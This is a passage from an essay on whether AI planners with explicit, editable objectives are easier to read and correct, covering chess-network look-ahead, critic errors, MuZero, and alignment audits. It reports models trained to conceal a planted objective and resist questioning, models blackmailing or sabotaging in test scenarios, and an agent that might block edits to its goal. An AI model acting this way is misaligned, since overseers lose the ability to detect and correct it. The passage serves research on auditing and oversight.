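These experiments followed a single line of play, so they couldn't show whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this on 609 puzzles where the network rated two moves about equally. Disrupting the first move of one line raised the probability of the other, as one would expect if the network were comparing them. Disrupting the third move often did the same. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although the probe was only slightly informative about the seventh. The same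 attention head carried information back from some of these later moves. Cruz cautions that the experiments can't settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

Together, the two studies show that a network used alongside explicit search also learned to look ahead. They do not show that it learned a rival goal. The future moves that the researchers could read out from the network were winning moves, which the engine's search also looks for. But the researchers mostly chose puzzles that the network solves, so they were unlikely to find a rival goal even if there was one.

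Mistakes provide better evidence. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move that a chess network would choose if it stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer found the winning move but the network's final output was a different one. Most of these puzzles called for a sacrifice, and in 68% of them the network chose a move that neither captured nor gave check. Its look-ahead was working normally, since the researchers could still find the winning continuation inside the network and show that it raised the probability of the right move.

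Sandmann and colleagues traced the change to the late layers, which increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. When they adjusted the network's internal numbers to weaken its emphasis on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously lost. On 10,000 ordinary puzzles, a similar adjustment raised the success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, though the network also failed some puzzles it used to solve.

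Leela's policy was not trained to show this caution in these positions. Its developers train it to match how often the search visits each move, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the lost puzzles, it spent an average of 93% of its visits on the winning move. Such positions probably never came up in training, and a habit that usually wins games carried over to positions where it loses. This is the closest research on Leela has come to finding a learned part that works against the explicit objective. It is a learned bias, and no one has shown that the network searches for ways to satisfy it.

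With the search switched back on, the engine found the winning moves if it had enough time. It needed more search than it would have with the policy from the second-to-last layer, because the final layer's bias made it search the wrong moves first. On puzzles where the final layer was already right, using that layer reduced the search needed. So the explicit objective overcame the bias, but this took extra computing time, which an agent that has to act quickly might not have.

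Leela also suggests why built-in search can encourage learned search. A network that has to reproduce the results of looking ahead will do better if it can look ahead itself. LeCun's policy, which copies the planner's results, may therefore learn a small planner of its own.

### The critic, the world model and the configurator

Researchers have found critics whose cost predictions are wrong, sometimes by enormous amounts, rather than critics that have developed objectives of their own. A critic with its own objective would predict low costs for states that served that objective. Both kinds of critic would mislead the planner in the same way, because it steers toward any state whose cost the critic underestimates.

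In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied TD-MPC2, a planner for simulated robots that has both a policy and a critic. They compared the critic's estimates with the rewards the policy earned. The estimate was 15% too high for a hopping robot whose actions consist of 4 numbers, 231% too high for a trotting dog with 36, and 2,159% too high for a running humanoid with 61.

They blame a mismatch between the planner and the policy. The critic learns to estimate how well the policy would do, but during training the planner chooses the actions. The agent therefore seldom visits the poor states the policy would have reached by itself, and the critic's mistakes about them go uncorrected. For example, an agent might look one step ahead and have a critic that overrates a dead end. When the agent starts near a reward of 10, it sees the reward and takes it every time, so it never learns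 that the dead end is worthless. When it starts somewhere else, the critic's mistake leads it into the dead end.

Looking further ahead reduces the damage. Suppose the world model and the search are perfect and the critic is never wrong by more than $\xi$. By a result that Lin and colleagues draw on, an agent that looks $H$ steps ahead then falls short of the best possible reward by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma^H}{1-\gamma^H}\,\xi$$

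where $\gamma$ is the discount on each later step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is 198 times the critic's error for an agent that looks one step ahead, 65 times for three steps and 19 times for ten. A longer plan leaves less to the critic but more to the world model, whose own errors grow with every predicted step.

To correct this, Lin and colleagues penalized the policy for choosing actions unlike those the planner had taken, which took fewer than ten lines of code. The penalty greatly reduced the overestimates in all four tasks where they had measured them, and it more than doubled the average score on a set of humanoid movement tasks. The old agents had made exaggerated movements, consistent with their inflated estimates, while the new ones moved cautiously.

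The planner can also correct a critic. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports that when researchers trained TD-MPC2 without its planner, the critic made the opposite mistake, greatly underestimating the rewards and predicting nearly the same value for every attempt. Training with the planner partly corrected this, because the planner tries many random actions, some of which lead to states the policy would have missed. So a critic's errors depend on how the explicit search and the learned parts interact in training, and you can't find them by reading the cost function.

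A world model with a hidden objective would distort its predictions to steer the planner toward plans that served that objective. Training a model only to predict the next state does not reward such distortion. In the discussion of LeCun's design, Byrnes was moderately optimistic that a module built narrowly for prediction would remain a predictor.

Some designers, however, train the world model for a different purpose. *VPFlow* (2026) describes one that learns to produce states from which the critic can forecast the right value, even if those states don't match the ones that really follow. In tests, the model's predictions drifted far from reality, but the agent still reached its goals. These results support the paper's conclusion that planning doesn't strictly require accurate predictions of states. But a world model trained this way depends on the critic, so it no longer provides an independent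 forecast that might expose the critic's mistakes about unfamiliar states.

The configurator would be the most worrying place for a hidden objective, because it sets the weights on the costs. LeCun's account of how it learns is too incomplete to test, but if its training rewarded finished tasks, that training would favor a low weight on any adjustable cost that slowed them down. The nearest existing systems are two-level planners, whose upper level searches over coarse actions that each cover several small ones. *CriticJEPA* (2026) notes that in one such system the search exploited the upper level's predictions, the kind of error that Tian and colleagues found in ordinary planners.

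The search procedure is ordinary code in most planners, but it can also be a network. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trains a network to improve a plan, given the critic's rating of the plan's final state and the direction in which changing the actions would improve that rating. The researchers keep the world model and the critic fixed and train the network to reach states that the critic rates well. This network is an optimizer by design, and people know what it optimizes because its training objective is the critic's score. They can also give it a new goal, since the critic judges each state against an encoded goal. However, the network may have learned to exploit this particular critic, and that behavior would be harder to remove than a setting in a hand-written search.

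### How much the search decides

In a tree search, the policy strongly influences which options the search examines at all. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and Atari video games, repeatedly simulates moves in a learned world model. At each step it follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,\pi(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n_a}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average result of that move so far, $\pi(a)$ is the probability the policy gives it, $n$ is the number of simulations so far, $n_a$ is how many of them tried this move, and $c$ is a number that starts at about 1.25. The last term makes the search try neglected moves eventually, but it does so in proportion to the policy's probability.

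Suppose a search is choosing between two moves. The familiar one keeps returning 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the untried one counts as 0. If the policy gives the untried move a 10% chance, the search first tries it after about 30 simulations. If the policy gives it 1%, that takes about 1,800 simulations, so an agent limited to 50 would never try the move, however highly its objective would score the result.

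Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, measured what search contributes to MuZero. They used eight tasks, including Go on a small board, two Atari games, simulated robots and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. They trained versions of MuZero that used search for different purposes and scored each on a scale where an untrained network gets 0% and the full MuZero gets 100%.

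| What the agent used deep search for | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it looked only one step ahead in training) | 46.7% |
| Working out what the policy should learn | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. When the researchers turned off search in the finished agent, so that the policy acted alone, the agent kept about nine tenths of its score. It depended heavily on search after training only in Go and Acrobot, a task in which it swings a jointed arm upright.

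These figures measure performance on the original objective, so they don't show directly how much the objective controls the agent. This kind of training is meant to produce a policy that agrees with the search. A better test would be to change the objective after training and see whether the search can override the old policy with a limited number of simulations. Hamrick and colleagues didn't try this, but their results suggest that MuZero's behavior comes mostly from its learned policy.

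More search didn't reliably increase the influence of the explicit part. With 625 simulations per move, far more than during training, the median score fell 4.7 percentage points below the normal agent's. Replacing the learned world model with a perfect simulator gained only about 2 points. Hamrick and colleagues also removed the policy from the search, which then tried every move in turn and relied on the critic to rate the results. The agent's performance collapsed, even with the perfect simulator. In Sokoban, which has five possible actions, trying each once and taking the one the critic rated highest worked much worse than letting the policy act alone. The critic had learned about moves the policy tended to make, and it was often wrong about the others.

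In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) found the same dependence in the world model. They trained MuZero on the Atari game Breakout and two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. They then compared the rewards that its world model predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards that followed. The less likely MuZero was to take a sequence, the less accurate the prediction was. On the two control tasks, world models saved early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agent developed later. More search won't find a better policy if the model doesn't predict that it is better.

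To test the search by itself, He and colleagues replaced the critic with simulated play to the end of the plan and gave every move the same starting probability. With a perfect simulator, this free search could find good actions. With MuZero's own world model it worked to some extent on the pole and failed completely on the other two tasks. Restoring the policy brought the search back to moves where the world model was accurate, and planning then improved on the policy in both control tasks but not in Breakout. (In their normal agents, with the critic in place, planning clearly beat the policy throughout training, so search mattered more here than in most of Hamrick's tasks.)

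This makes it hard to control an agent through its objective alone. The policy limits the effect of errors in the world model by keeping the planner close to familiar behaviour, much as a quantilizer's base distribution does. But if an engineer relies more on the policy, the agent's behaviour reflects more of what the policy learned under the old objective, and if the engineer gives the search more freedom, the agent acts more on untested predictions. A better world model would ease this conflict, as would retraining the policy whenever the objective changes.

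Some planners have no learned policy. The robot arm draws its first candidates at random, so its cost function and world model determine nearly all of its choices. But researchers are starting to add proposal networks to robot planners, because random candidates become inefficient as plans get longer. *CriticJEPA* lists several examples and reports that the source of the candidates determines how well the planner's comparisons translate into good actions.

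### Agents with no built-in search

An agent without an explicit objective may still use hidden search. Researchers examined an agent that learned Sokoban by trial and error and has no world model or planner in its code. According to *Searching for Goals*, a blog post on a later experiment, they found that the network had learned to plan many moves ahead by a form of bidirectional search, working forward from the present position and backward from the goal. Every Sokoban level needs its own solution, so the formula from Hubinger and colleagues favours learned search for this kind of task. The game made it infeasible to test whether people could give that search a different goal.

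*Searching for Goals* set out to test this in a game with more to do. Inspired by Wentworth's proposal to find a network's internal search process and retarget it, the researchers trained an agent with about 5 million parameters on Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters, which the researchers expected might encourage long-term planning.

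The researchers first looked for a representation of the agent's current goal by training probes to predict the goals it might be pursuing from the network's activations. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that saw only the agent's raw view of the game, because the best next step was usually obvious from the scene. The researchers then tried to redirect the agent by pushing its activations in the directions the probes had found, but it didn't take up the new goals.

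They had more success changing the agent's parameters. They trained copies of the agent further on new rewards, such as one for killing cows, then transferred only the parameters that had changed most into the original agent. Replacing between 500 and 50,000 of its 5 million parameters was enough for it to match the retrained copy on the new reward. Each new goal had its own set of parameters, though, and the researchers found no common place where they could insert any goal they liked. They concluded that the agent had reflexes tied to particular goals and no long-term planning that people could redirect.

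The Sokoban and Craftax agents both learned by trial and error without an explicit planner, but the Sokoban agent developed search and the Craftax agent apparently didn't. Researchers had to examine the trained networks' internals to find this out, whereas the designers of an explicit planner at least know where its main search is.

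## Can people read and correct the objective?

To correct a planner, people have to read its cost function, work out what the terms refer to, and change them without causing new problems. Knowing where the objective is located helps most with reading it.

### Reading it

The warehouse robot's objective, minutes plus $w$ times expected breakages, takes a few seconds to read. An objective is harder to read if it is a trained network, like the one Evers and colleagues use to predict reward. Developers know which file holds the network, but they have to run it on examples to find out which outcomes it scores as better.

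Finding an agent's goal is much harder when it has no cost function to read. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an exercise in which Anthropic researchers deliberately gave a language model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The researchers first trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. Its objective was to get high scores from reward models, even when those scores were mistaken, but a user would have noticed only oddities such as chocolate in a recipe.

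The three teams that had the model's parameters and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only chat with the model, did not.

Access to the training data seems to have mattered a great deal. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent attempted the same audit and succeeded only 13% of the time. It tended to get stuck on an early guess, and pooling the findings of many runs raised the success rate to 42%. The keys to success were searching the training data and using interpretability tools, which pick out patterns in a network's internal numbers. But Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, point out that the main tool of this kind had helped only when researchers trained it on the documents used to plant the objective. It may have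 worked largely as a roundabout way of searching those documents. If a goal arises by accident, there may be no such documents to search.

One auditing tool uses two copies of the model under investigation. One copy turns a list of the model's internal numbers into a paragraph of English, and the other tries to recover the numbers from the paragraph. Training rewards the pair when the recovered numbers match the originals. In a typical successful audit, the AI auditor asked the model for a recipe, saw that it included chocolate, and found that the tool's paragraphs at that point mentioned known biases of reward models.

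Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors who could not see the training data uncovered the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time with this tool and less than 3% of the time without it. That is an improvement, but auditors with the tool still failed more than five times in six. The tool also makes things up. One of its paragraphs quoted a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. A version trained on a later layer of the network never mentioned reward models.

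Asking the model directly doesn't work well either. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, gave a Llama model the same objective and then trained it to withstand questioning. Its confession rate fell to almost zero, even when the questioner already knew the secret. Models can also confess falsely. In *Did you lie?* (2026), an ordinary Llama model with no planted objective did so on 4 of 22 yes-or-no questions.

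These results come mostly from one planted objective, but *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator could submit ten guesses per run. One of them was right in 35.5% of runs when the investigator could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% when it had the best tool, which generates many varied prompts. With that tool, success rates were above 80% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations.

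*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that the results of tools that read a network's internals also depend on how the model was trained. So nobody knows whether success with planted behaviours carries over to ones that arise naturally, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) acknowledges. Auditors do better when the model isn't hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to openly sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones.

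Many people hope to catch bad goals by reading the reasoning that language models write out before they act. This method is becoming less dependable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

People can read a planner's hand-written cost without an audit, but they may need one for the critic and the policy, which can have biases of their own, as the chess network did. An explicit objective reduces how much people have to uncover by these methods, by an amount that depends on how much of the agent is learned.

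### Knowing what it refers to

Someone can read every symbol in a cost function that includes time and breakages and still not know what the agent will count as a breakage. A clock measures the time, but the world model predicts future breakages, so the meaning of the breakage term depends on what the model's internal states encode.

John Wentworth, who proposed retargeting a network's search, called the general difficulty the pointers problem. People care about things as they themselves understand them, such as a worker in pain, but a cost function can refer only to variables in the agent's model, and the model may have no variable for what people care about. A world model learns the distinctions that help it predict, so one trained on video of moving boxes may not learn to distinguish a worker resting on the floor from one who has collapsed. If the model represents both with the same numbers,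 no cost function computed from those numbers can penalize only the collapse.

Even a variable that exists can move, as Byrnes pointed out about LeCun's design. Suppose the warehouse robot's world model summarizes each trip with two numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$. The engineers discover that $z_1$ measures how hard the load shakes, from 0 to 1, and that $z_2$ measures how dark the aisle is. They write the cost as

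$$C = \text{minutes} + 10\,z_1$$

Some months later they retrain the world model on new video. The new version describes the same trips with a different pair of numbers:

$$z_1' = 0.6\,(\text{shaking}) + 0.8\,(\text{darkness}), \qquad z_2' = 0.8\,(\text{shaking}) - 0.6\,(\text{darkness})$$

Ordinary training doesn't prevent this. The two new numbers contain the same information as the old ones, since shaking is $0.6\,z_1' + 0.8\,z_2'$, so the model can predict just as well with either pair. But the cost function still adds ten times the first number.

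| Trip | Minutes | Shaking | Darkness | Cost before retraining | Cost after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the ramp | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 12 | 9.6 |
| Along the dark aisle | 6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 7 | 13.8 |

Before retraining, the robot takes the smooth, dark aisle, but afterwards it takes the ramp and shakes the glass because the penalty now applies mostly to darkness. The file that defines the objective would still contain the approved formula, and a test of the world model's accuracy would show no problem.

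The robot arm's cost function would still work after this change. It compares the camera's view with a goal photograph, and if the same encoder processes both, mixing the numbers in this way leaves the distance between them unchanged. It would fail if the encoder started giving darkness more weight, because a scene at night would then be further from a photograph taken by day. It would also fail if the engineers had saved the photograph as a list of numbers from the old encoder and never re-encoded it with the new one.

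Engineers can catch some of this drift by keeping a set of recorded trips that people have already judged and recomputing the penalty on each one whenever they retrain the model. In the example, the penalty for a smooth ride down the dark aisle would jump from 1 to 7.8, and the engineers could then replace $z_1$ in the formula with $0.6\,z_1 + 0.8\,z_2$. The check only covers the kinds of trip in the recordings. Freezing the part of the model that produces the numbers would stop the drift, but the agent could then never learn a distinction it had missed. The engineers could instead define the cost by the reading of a physical shock sensor strapped to the load. Retraining can't change what the sensor measures, but the reading is only a stand-in for unbroken glass, so Goodhart's law applies to it.

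### Changing it by editing and by training

When the warehouse owner raises $w$ from 1 to 5, the new value applies to the robot's next plan and every later one, including plans for aisles the owner has never seen. It also applies to every other robot that reads the same file. As with a new goal, though, any critic or policy that learned under the old value still needs retraining.

Developers of an end-to-end agent have to change its goals by training, and then find out how far the change generalises. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to fix a behaviour found in Anthropic's study of agentic misalignment, where models placed in fictional companies sometimes resorted to blackmail. They first generated scenarios much like the test, kept about 10,000 in which the model refused to misbehave, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Its rate of misbehaviour fell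 only from 22% to 15%.

The rate fell further, to about 3%, when the responses also discussed the model's ethical reasons for refusing, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of that data. But this training did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader audit. Kutasov and colleagues consider such a result risky, because it removes the misbehaviour that would warn developers but leaves most of the underlying problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios of this type, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved far more often than the models that followed it.

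Training that looked nothing like the test did generalize. In one dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, with no blackmail and no tools to misuse. Training on it matched the best result from the lookalike scenarios with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model also did better on the broader audit. The quality of the answers was critical. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written account of how it should behave, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

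So training can change a model's behaviour well beyond the examples, but nobody could have predicted from the examples alone which dataset would do it. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models given identical alignment training ended up with different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about the values they were supposed to have. The training examples don't determine what a model learns from them, just as the formula $10\,z_1$ didn't determine what the robot avoided.

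The change may also apply to a character rather than the whole network. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged a rival's research in a test more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. In December 2026, seven months after their report, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the report by Kutasov and colleagues, who found methods that work better but also say they can't rule out scenarios in which their models would cause harm.

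Editing the objective is clearly better than training when people already know which number is wrong. An owner who wants fewer broken glasses can change the weight on breaking them. There is no weight for "don't blackmail the engineer", and writing one would mean defining blackmail in terms of a world model's internal states. Training on good advice conveyed something close to that instruction without anyone writing a formula. This is the difficulty Byrnes raised with the intrinsic cost, and making the cost easy to edit doesn't help someone who can't say what to put in it.

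### When the edit goes the wrong way

If one person can correct an objective with a single keystroke, a typo can also make it wrong. In the warehouse, suppose somebody types $w = -5$ instead of $w = 5$. Plan A, which breaks one glass in 4 minutes, now scores $4 - 5 = -1$ and beats the careful plans, since the lowest score wins. A plan that took 6 minutes and smashed 20 glasses would score $6 - 100 = -94$, so a planner that searched further would find ways to break as much as possible. Its knowledge of how glass breaks, which it needed to keep the load safe, would be just as useful for breaking it.

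Something like this happened at OpenAI when Ziegler and colleagues were training a language model to write text that people rated highly (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). A change to their code reversed the sign of the reward. That would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also affected another part of the training, so the text stayed fluent. The researchers had told the raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else. They were asleep while it trained and discovered the problem only afterwards. They later suggested that any rater should be able to halt a training run, as workers on Toyota's assembly lines can stop the line.

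That model was a trained network with no objective to read at run time, so sign errors are not limited to planners. Its explicit part was the score used in training, and the error took a training run to affect its behaviour. A planner would act on a cost function with the wrong sign at its next step, but its owner could fix the behaviour by correcting the sign. OpenAI's researchers would have had to correct the code and train the model again.

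People can also reverse an objective deliberately. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes an experiment by researchers at a company whose software proposes new medicines. The software normally penalized candidates it predicted would be toxic, but for a conference on the misuse of science, the researchers had it reward toxicity instead. Within hours it proposed thousands of candidates that it rated as highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of them, and wrote that they had not previously thought of their work as dangerous.

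The same objection applies to guardrails. A good guardrail needs an accurate measure of harm, which would also be useful to someone who wanted to cause harm. People who have a language model's parameters can misuse it too, by training away its refusals, but that takes some data and some skill, whereas changing the sign of a harm measure takes neither.

### Who may edit

LeCun proposes making the guardrails immutable. That would stop a careless owner or a malicious user from reversing them, but it would also stop anyone from repairing them after retraining changed what they referred to, as it did with the shaking penalty. It seems better to let people change a guardrail but make it hard for anyone to do so alone.

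In the warehouse, a worker might choose the load and the destination, while the owner sets $w$ within a range that the manufacturer allows. Changing that range, or a hard limit on the risk of injury, might require two people. The second person could run the proposed cost function in a simulator on a few familiar trips and see whether the robot headed for the shelves. The software can also reject some errors, such as a negative weight on breakages, which never makes sense. This check would have stopped the mistake above before the robot moved.

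An approval rule should not slow down a person who wants to stop the robot or make it more cautious. Anyone nearby could have that power, as OpenAI's researchers wanted for their raters, while loosening a limit could require a signature. Because an edit reaches every robot at once, the owner would be wise to test it on one robot for a day first, though this gives up some of the speed that made editing attractive.

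A log of edits lets people find out what changed and restore the old value, though it can't undo damage such as the broken glass. A log that recorded only the formula would have shown no change in the example of the dark aisle, so it also needs to record which version of the world model the robot was using. In LeCun's architecture, it would also have to record changes made by the configurator, which adjusts the weights on costs without human involvement. The agent should not be able to write to the log or the approval system, since an agent that foresees an edit may have reason to prevent it, as the rock-gathering agent did.

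None of these measures would have stopped the drug researchers, because they were the people entitled to change the score and they agreed with one another. An approval rule protects against one person's error or malice inside an organization that wants to be careful. The only protection against an organization that doesn't want to be careful, or a thief with a copy of the software, is to control who gets the world model and the measure of harm.
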